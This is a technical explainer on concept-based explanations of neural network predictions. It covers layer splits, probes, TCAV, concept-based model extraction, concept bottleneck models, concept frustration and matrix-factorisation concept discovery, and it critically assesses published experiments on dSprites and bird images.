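# Explaining Neural Network Predictions Through Concepts in Intermediate Layers

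## What does it mean to split a network into concepts and an output?

Concept-based explanation methods describe what a trained neural network does through properties people recognise, such as the shape of an object, the colour of a bird's wing or the sex of a patient. Attribution methods, which are older, score input features, usually pixels, by how much they contributed to a prediction. The resulting heatmap shows where in an image the decisive evidence lies, but not what the network detected there, as Fel, Picard and colleagues object in *CRAFT* (2022). Concepts are meant to supply that information.

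Researchers have used the word "concept" to mean different things. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the field, list attributes that people define in advance, clusters of similar examples that a network forms on its own, representative training examples, and fragments of text describing a class. All of these fit a broad definition of a concept as a property of inputs whose presence or value can be expressed as a number or a vector.

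The dSprites dataset consists of computer-generated images, 64 by 64 pixels, each showing a white square, ellipse or heart at one of six scales, with varying position and rotation. In *Now You See Me (CME)*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020) trained a network to sort these images into 18 classes, one for each combination of shape and scale. The network classified every held-out image correctly.

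### The layer split

A neural network computes its answer in stages, or layers. Each layer takes in numbers, computes weighted sums of them and usually passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. Training sets the weights. A layer's outputs for one input are called its activations. The shape network takes in 4,096 pixel values. Three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position, produce grids of activations, and two dense layers produce lists. A last layer produces 18 class scores, or logits, which a fixed formula turns into probabilities. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

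Cut the network after any layer, and call everything up to the cut h and everything after it g. For an input x, h(x) is then the activations at the cut, and the whole network f satisfies

f(x) = g(h(x)), or f = g∘h for short,

where the circle means that the right-hand function acts first. This layer split is exact at every layer, because it only groups the network's own operations. It would hold just as well for a network with random weights, and so it explains nothing by itself: it swaps one long list of unnamed numbers for another. What it gives a researcher is a place to work. She can search h(x) for traces of a concept, or feed altered activations into g and watch the logits change.

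### The concept approximation

An explanation in terms of concepts needs a different pair of functions. The concept-extraction map p takes an input to its concept values, and the output map q takes concept values to a prediction. For a picture of the smallest heart, p should return the pair (heart, 0.5), and q should map that pair to the correct one of the 18 classes. The explanation is accurate only if f ≈ q∘p for the particular network and range of inputs it covers, which may not be the case.

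A network cannot be split exactly into concepts and an output if its output depends on information that the concepts leave out. Suppose a second network also distinguishes shapes on the left of the image from shapes on the right, giving it 36 classes. A small heart on the left and a small heart on the right have the same shape and scale, so q receives the same concept values for both and must give the same output. If the images divide evenly between left and right, no output map can match this network on more than half of them. Adding position to the concepts would fix this, but someone has to recognize that it is missing.

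A split is judged by its fidelity, the agreement between the rebuilt prediction and the network's own. Fidelity differs from accuracy, since an output map could name more birds correctly than the network does and be a poor account of the network because its answers differ. Kazhdan and colleagues call a network "concept-decomposable" when some split into concepts and an output map approximates it well. Using their extraction procedure, they found that the shape network qualified, with 99.3 percent fidelity, while a bird-species classifier described through 112 plumage and body attributes reached only about 74 percent.

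### Probes and concept activation vectors

For labelled concepts, p usually comes from a probe, a small, often linear model trained to predict the concept from a layer's activations. If r is the probe, then p = r∘h. High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that g uses it. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, warn that a probe may have picked up only a correlation.

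In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained two skin-cancer classifiers, one with a microscope-lens artefact pasted into 40 percent of its melanoma images and one without the artefact. When they then showed both networks images containing the artefact, the early layers of both encoded it because it was in the image. The networks differed only in later layers, where the one trained without the artefact filtered it out and the other carried it through to the logits. An auditor could not have distinguished the two networks by successfully probing an early layer for the artefact.

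A concept activation vector (CAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), goes a step further by relating the concept to the output. An analyst collects inputs that show the concept, say hearts, along with a set of random inputs, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The CAV is the vector v at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the hearts. Testing with CAVs (TCAV) then measures how the logit of class k responds to a tiny step in that direction:

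S(x) = ∇gₖ(h(x)) · v,

where gₖ is the part of g that computes logit k and ∇gₖ is its gradient with respect to the activations. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's inputs for which S(x) is positive. Any two sets of images will yield some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and accept a concept only if a t-test distinguishes its scores from 0.5. The score records the sign of the response and ignores its size: a concept that barely raises the logit of every large heart scores as high as one that decides the matter. Nor does TCAV rebuild the prediction. It supplies no q, and so there is no fidelity to measure.

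### Reused and fitted output maps

Researchers who do want the whole approximation can build q from the network itself. A decoder d reconstructs the activations from the concept values, and the network's remaining layers g compute the output from that reconstruction, so q = g∘d. Such a q is a reused output map. CRAFT, for example, expresses activations as non-negative mixtures of a few concept vectors, so it can reconstruct them from the concept values. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) treats the general form and bounds how far its predictions can differ from the network's when the reconstruction is close.

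A fitted output map is a new model, such as a decision tree or a logistic regression, trained to imitate the network's predictions from the concept values. For the shape network, a tree would branch first on shape and then on scale, which anyone could follow. But training rewards the tree only for giving the same answers as the network. Suppose the network uses the outline and the number of white pixels, and never isolates scale. Those two quantities together determine scale, so a tree over shape and scale could match the network on every image while misdescribing how the network computes its answers.

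*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note that its author labels very preliminary, shows the same thing happening in training. The original is a layer that computes absolute values, with two simple units for each coordinate. The imitation is a transcoder, a small network trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input while keeping few units active at once. When one particular data point made up 5 percent of the training data, the transcoder developed a unit devoted to that point, which the original does not have. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a related failure in a Boolean toy model, where the imitation replaces a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that together behave the same way. These toy cases, chosen because the true mechanism is known, show that matching outputs do not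 imply matching mechanisms, but they do not show how often the problem arises in large networks.

High fidelity can also arise from concepts that mean nothing. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, give a construction whose simplest version runs as follows. Let the activations lie in an m-dimensional subspace, so that h(x) = Uz for a fixed matrix U and some list z of m numbers. Now take as "concepts" at least m random weighted sums of the activations, c = P·h(x). Because the matrix PU almost surely loses no information, its pseudoinverse (PU)⁺ recovers z, and

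q(c) = g(U(PU)⁺c)

reproduces the network's prediction exactly. An output map flexible enough to learn this reconstruction will score perfectly on random numbers. The formula has the form g∘d, too, so reusing the network's own layers offers no protection.

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, conclude that q should be as simple as possible, ideally linear, because it stands for the reasoning a person must do to get from the concepts to the prediction. They propose a sanity check, that explanations with randomised concepts should score worse, and report that earlier measures based on reconstruction fail it. Their argument is persuasive for explanations meant for people. Reusing the network's own later layers as q is still useful because it preserves the network's actual computation, though those layers remain as opaque as before. A simple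 fitted map is transparent but may be a different computation.

### Three meanings of "multivariate"

The literature applies words like "multivariate" and "multi-dimensional" to concepts in senses that are easy to confuse.

A concept can be **multi-valued**. Shape has three values and scale has six. Many methods accept only yes-or-no concepts and would replace these two with nine, such as "is a square" and "is an ellipse". Kazhdan and colleagues point out that this takes more computation and allows contradictions, because nothing then prevents a method from labelling one image both a square and an ellipse.

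A concept can be **multi-dimensional**, occupying more than one direction in the space of activations. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) defines a concept as a linear subspace, which may be a line, a plane or something larger. A concept with more values does not necessarily need more dimensions. All six scales could lie in order along a single line, while the three shapes need a plane if their typical activations form a triangle. Kůr and colleagues allow for multi-dimensional concepts by separating the vector that represents a concept from the single number that measures how strongly it is present.

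Finally, an analysis can treat several concepts **jointly**. Suppose that most hearts in a test set are large. Scale, if studied alone, will then appear to matter even to a network that responds only to shape. ICON, the method of Rane and colleagues, measures how much of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains given all the other concepts and the outcome. They tested it on the skin-cancer network trained without the microscope artefact, using test sets in which the artefact's correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. A linear probe's score for the artefact rose with the correlation, reaching 12 percent of the total across all concepts and classes. ICON's score for it stayed below 1 percent in the last two layers.

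### Building a network around concepts

A concept bottleneck model is trained from the start to predict through concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) resize one layer to have one unit per concept and use concept labels to train each unit to match its concept. They compare three training schemes: p and q separately, each on true labels; p first, then q on p's outputs; or both together, with a weight that trades concept error against task error. If the model mistakes a large heart for a small one, a user can intervene by correcting the scale value, and q then makes a new prediction. In their tests, the constraint had little effect on accuracy. Jointly trained models graded knee X-rays slightly better than a standard network (a typical error of 0.418 grades against 0.441) but misidentified more birds (19.9 percent against 17.5 percent).

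In a bottleneck model, f = q∘p holds by construction, so fidelity is not in doubt, but the explanation applies to the new model rather than to a network that was already trained. Training a bottleneck model on the same bird photographs as an existing classifier doesn't show how that classifier works. The representations differ measurably. Linear probes on Koh and colleagues' standard bird network got 9.3 percent of concept labels wrong, while the bottleneck models got about 3 percent wrong. Post-hoc bottleneck models fall in between. They keep the trained front part h, add a concept layer, and train a new classifier on top, which often learns to predict the correct labels rather than the old network's answers.

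Building concepts into a network does not guarantee that they match their names. In *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) state the underlying assumption that once the concepts are known, the input holds no further information about the label. This assumption looks badly wrong on the standard bird benchmark. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the human annotations of each photograph, and the best identified the right species 37.5 percent of the time. Widely used bottleneck models exceed 70 percent. The annotations are noisy, with a single annotator per image, so 37.5 percent is a reference point rather than a strict ceiling. But when Saralajew and colleagues restricted each visual feature to a small patch of the image, the species accuracy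 recoverable from the concept scores fell from 72 to 43 percent. Much of the extra information in the scores for concepts like "red wing" had evidently come from the rest of the bird or its surroundings.

### Notation

Throughout, h is the first part of the network and g is the rest, while p maps inputs to concepts and q maps concepts to predictions. Papers use no standard notation, and several swap g and h.

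| Work | Front part | Back part | Position of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vielhaben and colleagues | h | g | a layer's activations |
| Kůr and colleagues | h | g | a layer's activations |
| Fel and colleagues | g | h | a layer's activations |
| Kim and colleagues | f | h | a layer's activations |
| Kumar and Ahuja | g | f | a layer's activations |
| Koh and colleagues | g | f | the concepts, so g is p and f is q |

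## How are labelled concepts read from several layers and used to rebuild predictions?

When people have already named the concepts and labelled some examples, a researcher can train the concept-extraction map p on a network's activations. A probe does this for one concept at one layer, but the best layer may differ between concepts. Colour may be easiest to read near the input, and the shape of a whole object only much later. Concept-based model extraction (CME), which Kazhdan and colleagues proposed in 2020, therefore lets each concept have its own layer, then fits an output map that rebuilds the network's predictions from the extracted concepts. CME is a good starting point because it is simple and every step is explicit.

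### One probe for each concept and layer

CME tests whether a trained network is concept-decomposable. The definition of concept-decomposable sets no threshold for how good the approximation must be, so in practice the test gives a fidelity score rather than a yes or no.

The method needs the network, its training inputs and concept labels for a small part of those inputs. The analyst computes the activations hₗ(x) of all the training inputs at every layer l. For each concept i at each layer, she then trains a separate probe rᵢₗ that predicts the concept's value from that layer's activations, so ten layers and six concepts give sixty probes. A single probe can distinguish all three shapes in the dSprites images.

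On those images, Kazhdan and colleagues trained the probes with Label Spreading, an algorithm that links inputs with similar activations and passes known labels along those links to unlabelled inputs. This works well in a layer where the images form one cluster per concept value, because a few labels in each cluster are then enough. On photographs of birds, they used logistic regression because it performed better.

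For each concept they keep the probe from the layer with the lowest error rate and discard the others:

pᵢ(x) = rᵢₗ(hₗ(x)), with l chosen to minimise the error of rᵢₗ.

To obtain q, they run p on the whole training set and pair each list of predicted concept values with the class the network predicted for that input. They then train a decision tree or a logistic regression on these pairs. Because the targets are the network's predictions, q also learns to reproduce the network's mistakes. And because q is trained on p's predicted concept values rather than the true ones, it can compensate for errors that p makes consistently.

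If p reads colour at one layer and shape at another, no single cut separates the concepts from the rest of the network, so the remaining layers cannot serve as q. CME always fits an output map instead. The layer with the lowest error is where a concept is easiest to read, but the network may not use the concept there. In the skin-cancer network that filtered out the microscope artefact in its later layers, an early layer would be selected for the artefact, which would then appear among the extracted concepts. Only q could then indicate that the artefact had no effect on the diagnosis, and it might fail to do so if the artefact and melanoma often occurred together in the training images.

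### Two sprite networks and a bird classifier

Kazhdan and colleagues kept 36,864 of the 737,280 images in dSprites by using half the positions along each axis and one rotation in five. They trained two networks with the same architecture, one that classifies only shape and the 18-class network. Both classified every held-out image correctly. A network cannot do this without responding to the concepts that define its classes, so the researchers knew which concepts CME should find. Position and rotation should be harder to read, since neither classification task depends on them.

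They labelled the concepts in 100 images, which gave five or six images for each combination of shape and scale. The probes recovered the relevant concepts accurately and the irrelevant ones poorly. The rebuilt predictions matched the shape network's predictions on every test image and the 18-class network's on nearly every one.

The second experiment used Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The network was Inception-v3, a large convolutional network already trained on general photographs, which the team trained further on birds. It identified the species correctly in 82.7 percent of photographs. The concepts were 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. CME had needed few concept labels for the sprites, but it needed more for the birds. It received them for 15 photographs of each species, or 3,000 photographs in total, about a quarter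 of the dataset.

As a baseline, Kazhdan and colleagues used a version of a classifier from *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018), a study of how convolutional filters encode concepts. Earlier researchers had matched concepts to single filters, mostly by looking at each filter's strongest responses, and Fong and Vedaldi argued that this favours cases that happen to be easy to interpret. The baseline averages each filter's response over all positions in the image and applies logistic regression to the averages to detect one yes-or-no concept. Kazhdan and colleagues added an output map fitted in the same way as CME's.

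The bird comparison also included a saved concept bottleneck model from Koh and colleagues, in which p was trained before q. This model was trained on photographs, concept labels and species names, without using the network it was compared with.

| Network | Accuracy of the network | Fidelity of CME | Fidelity of Net2Vec | Fidelity of the bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, 3 classes | 100% | 100.0% | 24.5% | not tested |
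| Shape and scale, 18 classes | 100% | 99.3% | 38.3% | not tested |
| Bird species, 200 classes | 82.7% | 74.4% | 73.8% | 77.5% |

### What the comparison with Net2Vec can show

The very large gap on the sprites may come from CME's access to later layers rather than its freedom to choose among layers. The baseline could read only convolutional layers. Kazhdan and colleagues gave it the best of these, which was the third and last, but the sprite networks have two more layers after it, both dense. In the 18-class network, CME found shape and scale in the dense layers. CME was therefore reading later layers than the baseline, possibly including the final-layer features, so the experiment cannot show that earlier layers contain anything that final-layer features lack.

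The dense layers compute the right class every time from the last convolutional layer's activations alone, so those activations contain all the necessary information. The gap therefore also doesn't measure how much that layer encodes about shape, because the baseline failed to extract information that was there. Averaging over positions discards the spatial arrangement of the responses, which may be much of the evidence for an outline. The baseline also had to turn "shape" into three separate yes-or-no questions and take the most confident yes, and its logistic regression could draw only linear boundaries. Any of these could have caused the failure, but the experiment can't show which did because it changed them all at once.

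The baseline's score of 24.5 percent is oddly low, because the three shapes are equally common and always answering "square" would score about 33 percent. The same baseline reached 38.3 percent on the 18-class task, where a constant answer would score less than 6 percent. That task requires naming both shape and scale, so the baseline must have named the shape correctly at least 38.3 percent of the time. The two scores come from separately trained networks, but that hardly explains why the baseline did worse than guessing on the easier task. The low score seems more likely to come from a fault in how the baseline was fitted than from a property of the layer.

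The bird data allow a fairer comparison because the concepts are all yes-or-no and the convolutional block that the baseline read lies close to the output. Here CME, which chooses a layer for each concept, did not measurably outperform the baseline, which reads a single late layer. On the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, CME averaged 86.3 percent across concepts and the baseline 85.9. The methods differed in fidelity by 0.6 points, far less than the spread of about 3 points between repeated runs of each method.

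The bottleneck model's 77.5 percent fidelity is more troubling, because that model had learned nothing from the network yet agreed with it more often than CME's reconstruction did. Two classifiers that are usually right will usually agree, however they work. Agreement on the network's mistakes is more informative, and the published figures give a rough lower bound for it. CME's predictions were correct for 70.8 percent of the photographs, so at least 3.6 points of its 74.4 percent fidelity must come from photographs where it gave the same wrong species as the network. The corresponding minimum for the bottleneck model, which was correct 75.7 percent of the time, is 1.8 points. This is weak evidence that CME captured something particular to this network. Reporting fidelity separately for the network's errors would have measured this directly.

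Kazhdan and colleagues conclude that the bird network is not concept-decomposable and relies on information outside the 112 attributes. They may well be right, since the network outperforms a model restricted to those attributes. But fidelity can also be low because p incorrectly predicts concepts that the network does use, and p made many errors.

### How concept errors accumulate

An average over concepts doesn't show how those errors are distributed across images. Suppose p gets the shape right on 90 percent of the sprites and the scale right on 90 percent. It gets both right on 90 percent if the errors fall on the same images, but on only 80 percent if they never coincide. A prediction in the 18-class task needs both concepts, so the two cases impose different limits on q even though the average concept accuracy is the same.

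Kazhdan and colleagues therefore introduced misprediction overlap (MPO), defined for each number m as

MPO(m) = the fraction of test inputs on which p gets at least m relevant concepts wrong.

MPO(1) is 0.1 in the first case above and 0.2 in the second. A perfect p would give zero for every m from 1 upwards.

With 112 concepts, even low error rates add up. If p got each attribute wrong 3 percent of the time and the errors were independent, about 97 percent of the photographs would have at least one wrong attribute. CME's measured MPO(4) was 0.25, so a quarter of the test photographs had four or more attributes wrong. The Net2Vec baseline stayed within one percentage point of CME at every m, and the bottleneck model did better than both.

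How much these errors matter depends on how redundant the concepts are. In the 18-class sprite task, one wrong concept usually makes the prediction wrong. Two bird species may differ in a dozen attributes, so q can still predict the right species despite several mistakes. The bird analysis treated all 112 attributes as relevant, so it counted errors on attributes that q might hardly use. MPO describes well where p fails, but for the birds it does not give a limit on accuracy.

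### Correcting the bird concepts

Kazhdan and colleagues also tested whether better concept values would have improved accuracy. They first trained a logistic regression to predict the species from the annotated attributes alone, and it was 96.4 percent accurate. They ranked the attributes by the size of their coefficients and found that the top 32 were enough for more than 96 percent accuracy. They then took CME's predictions for these 32 and replaced them with the annotated values one attribute at a time, starting with the most important, training a new q at each step. Accuracy rose to more than 96 percent, about 14 points above the original network.

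The attributes predicted by the bottleneck model gave the same result. The team inferred that a network could gain up to 14 points by learning to use these 32 attributes properly. They also inferred that the photographs do not contain enough information for a model to learn the attributes, since even a model trained on concept labels had not learned them well enough.

This result was almost inevitable, and no network was improved in reaching it. Once all 32 values come from the annotations, q receives no input from the network or the photograph, so the last step repeats the initial regression.

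The annotations also reveal an unusual amount about the species. Koh and colleagues, who prepared them, found the original marks noisy because some annotators called a belly red where others called it rufous. They took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half the crows in the data have black wings, all crows are marked as having them. Every photograph of a species then has the same 112 values. Eight yes-or-no answers would be enough in principle to tell 200 species apart, and q received 32, so correcting the concepts came close to giving q the name of the species. Saralajew and colleagues' classifiers, which had to work from each photograph's own marks, did far worse.

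Koh and colleagues had corrected concepts in their own bottleneck models. They call their bird results "optimistic" because the labels are shared and because they assume that the person making the corrections never errs. Their test was stricter in one respect because they left q unchanged. A retrained q adapts to its inputs, but a fixed q benefits from a correction only if it already uses the concept in the intended sense. Their knee X-rays also avoid the problem of shared labels, because radiologists assessed most of the concepts image by image. Correcting two of the ten concepts for the X-rays reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3.

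Correction did not always help. In one jointly trained X-ray model, which weighted the final grade much more heavily than the concepts, supplying the true concept values made the predictions slightly worse. CME's correction experiment would have missed such a failure because it fitted a new q every time.

### When the task needs less of a concept

The sprite networks' task depended on the exact shape, which made shape easy to read from them. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, varied how much the task depended on the concept. The first task was to name the shape, and the second was to say whether it was a heart. In the third, the correct answer was "yes" if the shape was a heart or had one of the three largest scales, but not both.

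With 500 labelled images, about 1 percent of the total, CME predicted the task labels accurately on all three tasks. Its concept accuracy fell from each task to the next. This makes sense because a network trained only to pick out hearts can do so without distinguishing squares from ellipses.

That is a defect for someone who wants a cheap way to label images, but it matters less for explaining the network, where the aim is to find the distinctions the network preserves. But the third task shows how a correct prediction can rest on wrong concepts. The correct answer is "yes" for both a small heart and a large square. If p mistook one for the other, it would get both the shape and the scale wrong, and q would still give the right answer. Fidelity therefore has to be reported alongside concept accuracy.

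The main purpose of the paper was a comparison with disentanglement methods, which train a model to compress each image into a short list of numbers and redraw the image from them, in the hope that each number will track one factor, such as position or colour. Without labels, the factors may not mean anything to a person, so Kazhdan and colleagues also tested a weakly supervised version that learns from pairs of images differing in only a few factors. Both this version and bottleneck models needed labels for almost 40 percent of the training images before their average concept accuracy passed 60 percent. The team left CME out of that test because its accuracy depends so much on the task, so the figure does not establish that CME needs fewer labels to reach the same accuracy.

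Another weakness of the disentanglement method is that it favours concepts that change many pixels, because it learns by redrawing images. When the team spaced the sprites' positions further apart without changing the number of positions, the method became much worse at learning shape, scale and rotation. Bottleneck models were far less sensitive to the change.

### Charting concepts at every layer

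CME keeps only the best layer for each concept, while BAGEL, the tool Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025) present in *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, keeps every layer. BAGEL also trains one logistic regression per concept and layer, using filter responses averaged over the image, as the Net2Vec baseline did. It then averages the output of each of these probes over all the images of a class. For example, averaging the snow probe's output over husky images estimates, at each layer, how often the network's activations indicate snow when the picture shows a husky. BAGEL compares this estimate with the share of husky pictures in the dataset that contain snow.

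The results appear as a graph linking classes to concepts. A link is green if both the dataset's figure and the network's exceed a threshold (normally 0.5), blue if only the dataset's does, and red if only the network's does. For three of the five datasets, CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, supplies the concept labels, so its labelling errors carry over into the comparison.

Chorna and colleagues found colours and textures mainly in layers near the input, and object parts in later layers. For a network trained to tell huskies from wolves, the graph for a late block had red links to "forest", "mountain" and "wood". They suggest that the network had learned to associate these backgrounds with one of the classes.

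A link can also turn red simply because a rare concept is hard to read at that layer. The probes are trained with weights that make the presence and absence of a concept count equally, however rare it is, so a probe that has learned nothing assigns every image a probability of about 0.5. The average for a rare concept can then reach the threshold. A chart of each probe's accuracy on new images would help to separate the two explanations.

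Chorna and colleagues tested BAGEL by checking how many of the five concepts most strongly tied to a class in the dataset it could recover. The figures here are averages across eight network architectures, using the best layer of each. On huskies and wolves, BAGEL's F1-based score recovered 88 percent and TCAV 60 percent. TCAV was ahead on cats and dogs, with 90 percent against 80, and on two species of fox, with 100 against 60. BAGEL's results also depended heavily on the score used. A second score, which measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities, recovered 35 percent on cats and dogs and 100 percent on the foxes.

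Chorna and colleagues acknowledge that a method can also score well on the test by finding biases in the dataset that the network may not have learned. BAGEL has no output map, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction could be rebuilt from the concepts it charts.

### When the list of concepts is incomplete

All these methods start from a list of concepts that somebody has chosen. Low fidelity may mean the list is incomplete, but it doesn't show what is missing. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for traces of a missing concept in the relations between the known ones.

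Parisini and colleagues give the example of a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, one distance grows as the other shrinks, but both can shrink together if the traveller dives into the ocean. Depth, which the traveller doesn't track, has changed how the two distances relate. The paper calls such a hidden concept frustrating, by analogy with magnetic systems in which the forces among three particles cannot all be satisfied at once.

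To detect frustration, they represent each known concept by a direction in activation space, taken from a bottleneck model. A sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units at a time, supplies further directions without labels. They then train a small classifier on the task and compare directions by their effect on its output. The similarity of two directions u and v is

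s(u, v) = uᵀFv / √(uᵀFu · vᵀFv),

where F is the average of P(1 − P)∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ over inputs near the decision boundary. Here ℓ is the classifier's logit, ∇ℓ its gradient with respect to the activations and P the predicted probability. Two known directions u₁ and u₂ and an unlabelled direction d are frustrated if s(u₁, u₂) has the opposite sign to the product s(u₁, d) · s(u₂, d). In the example, the two distances oppose each other, yet both oppose depth. The frustration score of a pair of concepts is the size of that product for the unlabelled direction where the conflict is strongest.

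The averaging in F is essential. At a single input, only movement along ∇ℓ counts, so every similarity is either 1 or −1 and the signs are always consistent. A conflict can arise only when the gradient points in different directions at different inputs. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so the score would be zero whatever concepts were missing. The score therefore partly reflects which classifier the analyst trained.

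In 50 simulations of each kind of world, the average score was 0.198 for a round Earth and 0.126 for a flat one. The difference is statistically reliable, and ordinary geometric similarity did not detect it. But depth has no effect on the two distances in the flat world, so the score there should have been near zero. A value of 0.126 would be hard to interpret for a real network, where there is no second world to compare it with.

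Parisini and colleagues also derive how accurate a prediction from an incomplete list can be. Suppose that a yes-or-no label depends on whether a score τ is positive, and that τ is a weighted sum of normally distributed concepts plus noise. Split τ into S, the part that the known concepts predict, and R, the independent remainder. The best available guess is the sign of S, and it is wrong only when R is large enough to flip the sign. Its accuracy is

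1/2 + (1/π) · arctan(σ_S / σ_R),

where σ_S and σ_R are the standard deviations of the two parts. If the known concepts predict nothing, this gives 50 percent. If the two parts vary equally it gives 75 percent, and if S varies three times as much as R, about 90. With the network's output in place of the true label, the same formula would give the highest possible fidelity, provided that the assumptions hold.

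The variance of S has three components. The first is the contribution of the known concepts. The second comes from missing concepts that correlate with known ones and can be partly inferred from them, and it always raises accuracy. The third raises accuracy if the inferred contribution acts in the same direction as the known concepts and lowers it if it acts against them.

The experiments on synthetic data fit this account less well than one might expect. Over 600 datasets, bottleneck models averaged 78.3 percent accuracy when the missing concepts were independent of the known ones, 71.8 percent when they reinforced the correlations among the known ones, and 69.9 percent when they conflicted with those correlations (frustration). Frustration itself thus accounts for about 2 points of the loss, and correlation of either kind for most of it. According to the formula, the best achievable accuracy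 should have risen, because missing concepts can be partly inferred from known ones they correlate with, and the component that can be negative averaged close to zero. But the models predicted the known concepts much less accurately, with mean squared error rising from 2.1 to 40.9 in the reinforcing case and 63.7 in the conflicting case. The models seem to have lost accuracy mainly by mispredicting the known concepts rather than by lacking others.

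Two tests used real data. The first involved detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, with positive and negative sentiment as the known concepts and sentiment intensity as the missing one. The second involved distinguishing gulls from terns in 887 of the CUB photographs, with white upperparts and a gull-like shape as the known concepts and a solid wing pattern as the missing one. Adding the third concept reduced the frustration between the first two from 0.045 to 0.005 for the headlines and from 0.068 to 0.006 for the birds. Both differences only just reach significance (p = 0.0488), and they come from ten rounds of cross-validation that share most of their training data, so the true uncertainty is larger than the p-value suggests. Accuracy rose from 72.8 to 80.5 percent for the headlines and from 63.9 to 75.5 percent for the birds, but neither gain was statistically significant.

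In both tests the researchers chose a third concept that they already knew conflicted with the other two. The tests show that the score can fall when the right concept is added to the list. They would be more convincing if the score stayed high after the researchers added a concept that was equally relevant to the task but did not conflict with the others. The method has also yet to find a concept that nobody had thought of. If it did, it would provide an unlabelled direction in activation space, and somebody would still have to work out what it represents.

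## How are concepts found when nobody has labelled them?

Without labels, an analyst first looks for patterns that recur in a layer's activations and then tries to work out what each one means. Most methods find these patterns with a concept autoencoder, which pairs the decoder d of a reused output map with an encoder e that turns a layer's activations into concept values. Training brings the activations that d restores from these values as close as possible to the originals.

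The concept-extraction map is then p = e∘h, and the whole approximation reads

f(x) ≈ g(d(e(h(x)))).

The decoder is usually linear. Each concept i has a vector vᵢ, with one entry for each channel of the layer. The decoder multiplies each vector by its concept value uᵢ and adds the results.

If one set of vectors reconstructs the activations well, so does any other set that spans the same space, because the encoder can adjust the values to compensate. Good reconstruction alone therefore can't single out one set of concepts, so every method adds a constraint that largely determines which patterns it finds.

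### Non-negative matrix factorisation

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) proposed ICE, which, like CRAFT, requires every number in the decomposition to be zero or positive. To find concepts for the class "chain saw" in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, CRAFT starts with the images that the network classifies as chain saws. It includes the misclassified ones, because using only correctly classified images would hide biases and failures. It cuts random crops from these images, resizes each crop to the network's input size, and averages each channel of the activations over all positions, which gives one row of numbers per crop.

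ICE instead takes whole images labelled with the class and makes a row for each position in the last convolutional layer. For the image classifier ResNet-50, that normally means 49 rows per image, each with 2,048 numbers.

Stacking the rows gives a matrix A. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) looks for two smaller matrices that minimise

‖A − UV‖², subject to U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. V holds the concept vectors, one per row. U holds the concept values, with a row for each row of A and a column for each concept.

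If a layer had three channels, and the vectors were (1, 0, 2) for a saw blade and (0, 1, 1) for an engine, a crop with activations (2, 3, 7) would contain two units of blade and three of engine. Because neither the vectors nor the amounts can be negative, no concept can cancel part of another, so each vector tends to describe a part that some crops show and others lack. The constraint suits layers that end with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

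Finding the best U and V together is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. The usual algorithm alternates between solving for U with V fixed and solving for V with U fixed. Each step is easy, but the process may stop at a solution that is only locally best, and a different starting point may produce different concepts. Encoding a new image x means solving a small optimisation problem rather than applying a formula. The analyst keeps V fixed and finds the non-negative values u that minimise ‖h(x) − uV‖².

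The concepts still have no names, so CRAFT displays the crops with the highest value for each one, and a person looks for what the crops share. For chain saws, Fel and colleagues identified the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. In a separate step, they use Sobol indices to calculate how much each concept contributes to the prediction. ICE ranks whole images by their average value for a concept, rescales the values within each image to between 0 and 1, and highlights the areas above 0.5.

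In the procedure that Zhang and colleagues describe, ICE's factorisation pools the rows from all positions, so two patches with the same activations receive the same concept values wherever they lie. The CRAFT paper objects that ICE treats grass at the bottom of an image and grass at the top as different concepts, but this does not follow from that procedure. ICE can also locate a concept directly, whereas CRAFT averages over positions and must trace the concept value back to the pixels.

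### What each constraint costs

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that the main extraction methods all minimise the same reconstruction error under different constraints. Statisticians call this family of problems dictionary learning.

K-means clustering assigns each input exactly one concept. Each concept vector is the average of the activations in a cluster, so every reconstruction resembles activations the network has produced. But a crop showing both a blade and an engine is assigned to only one of those concepts, unless the combination has its own cluster.

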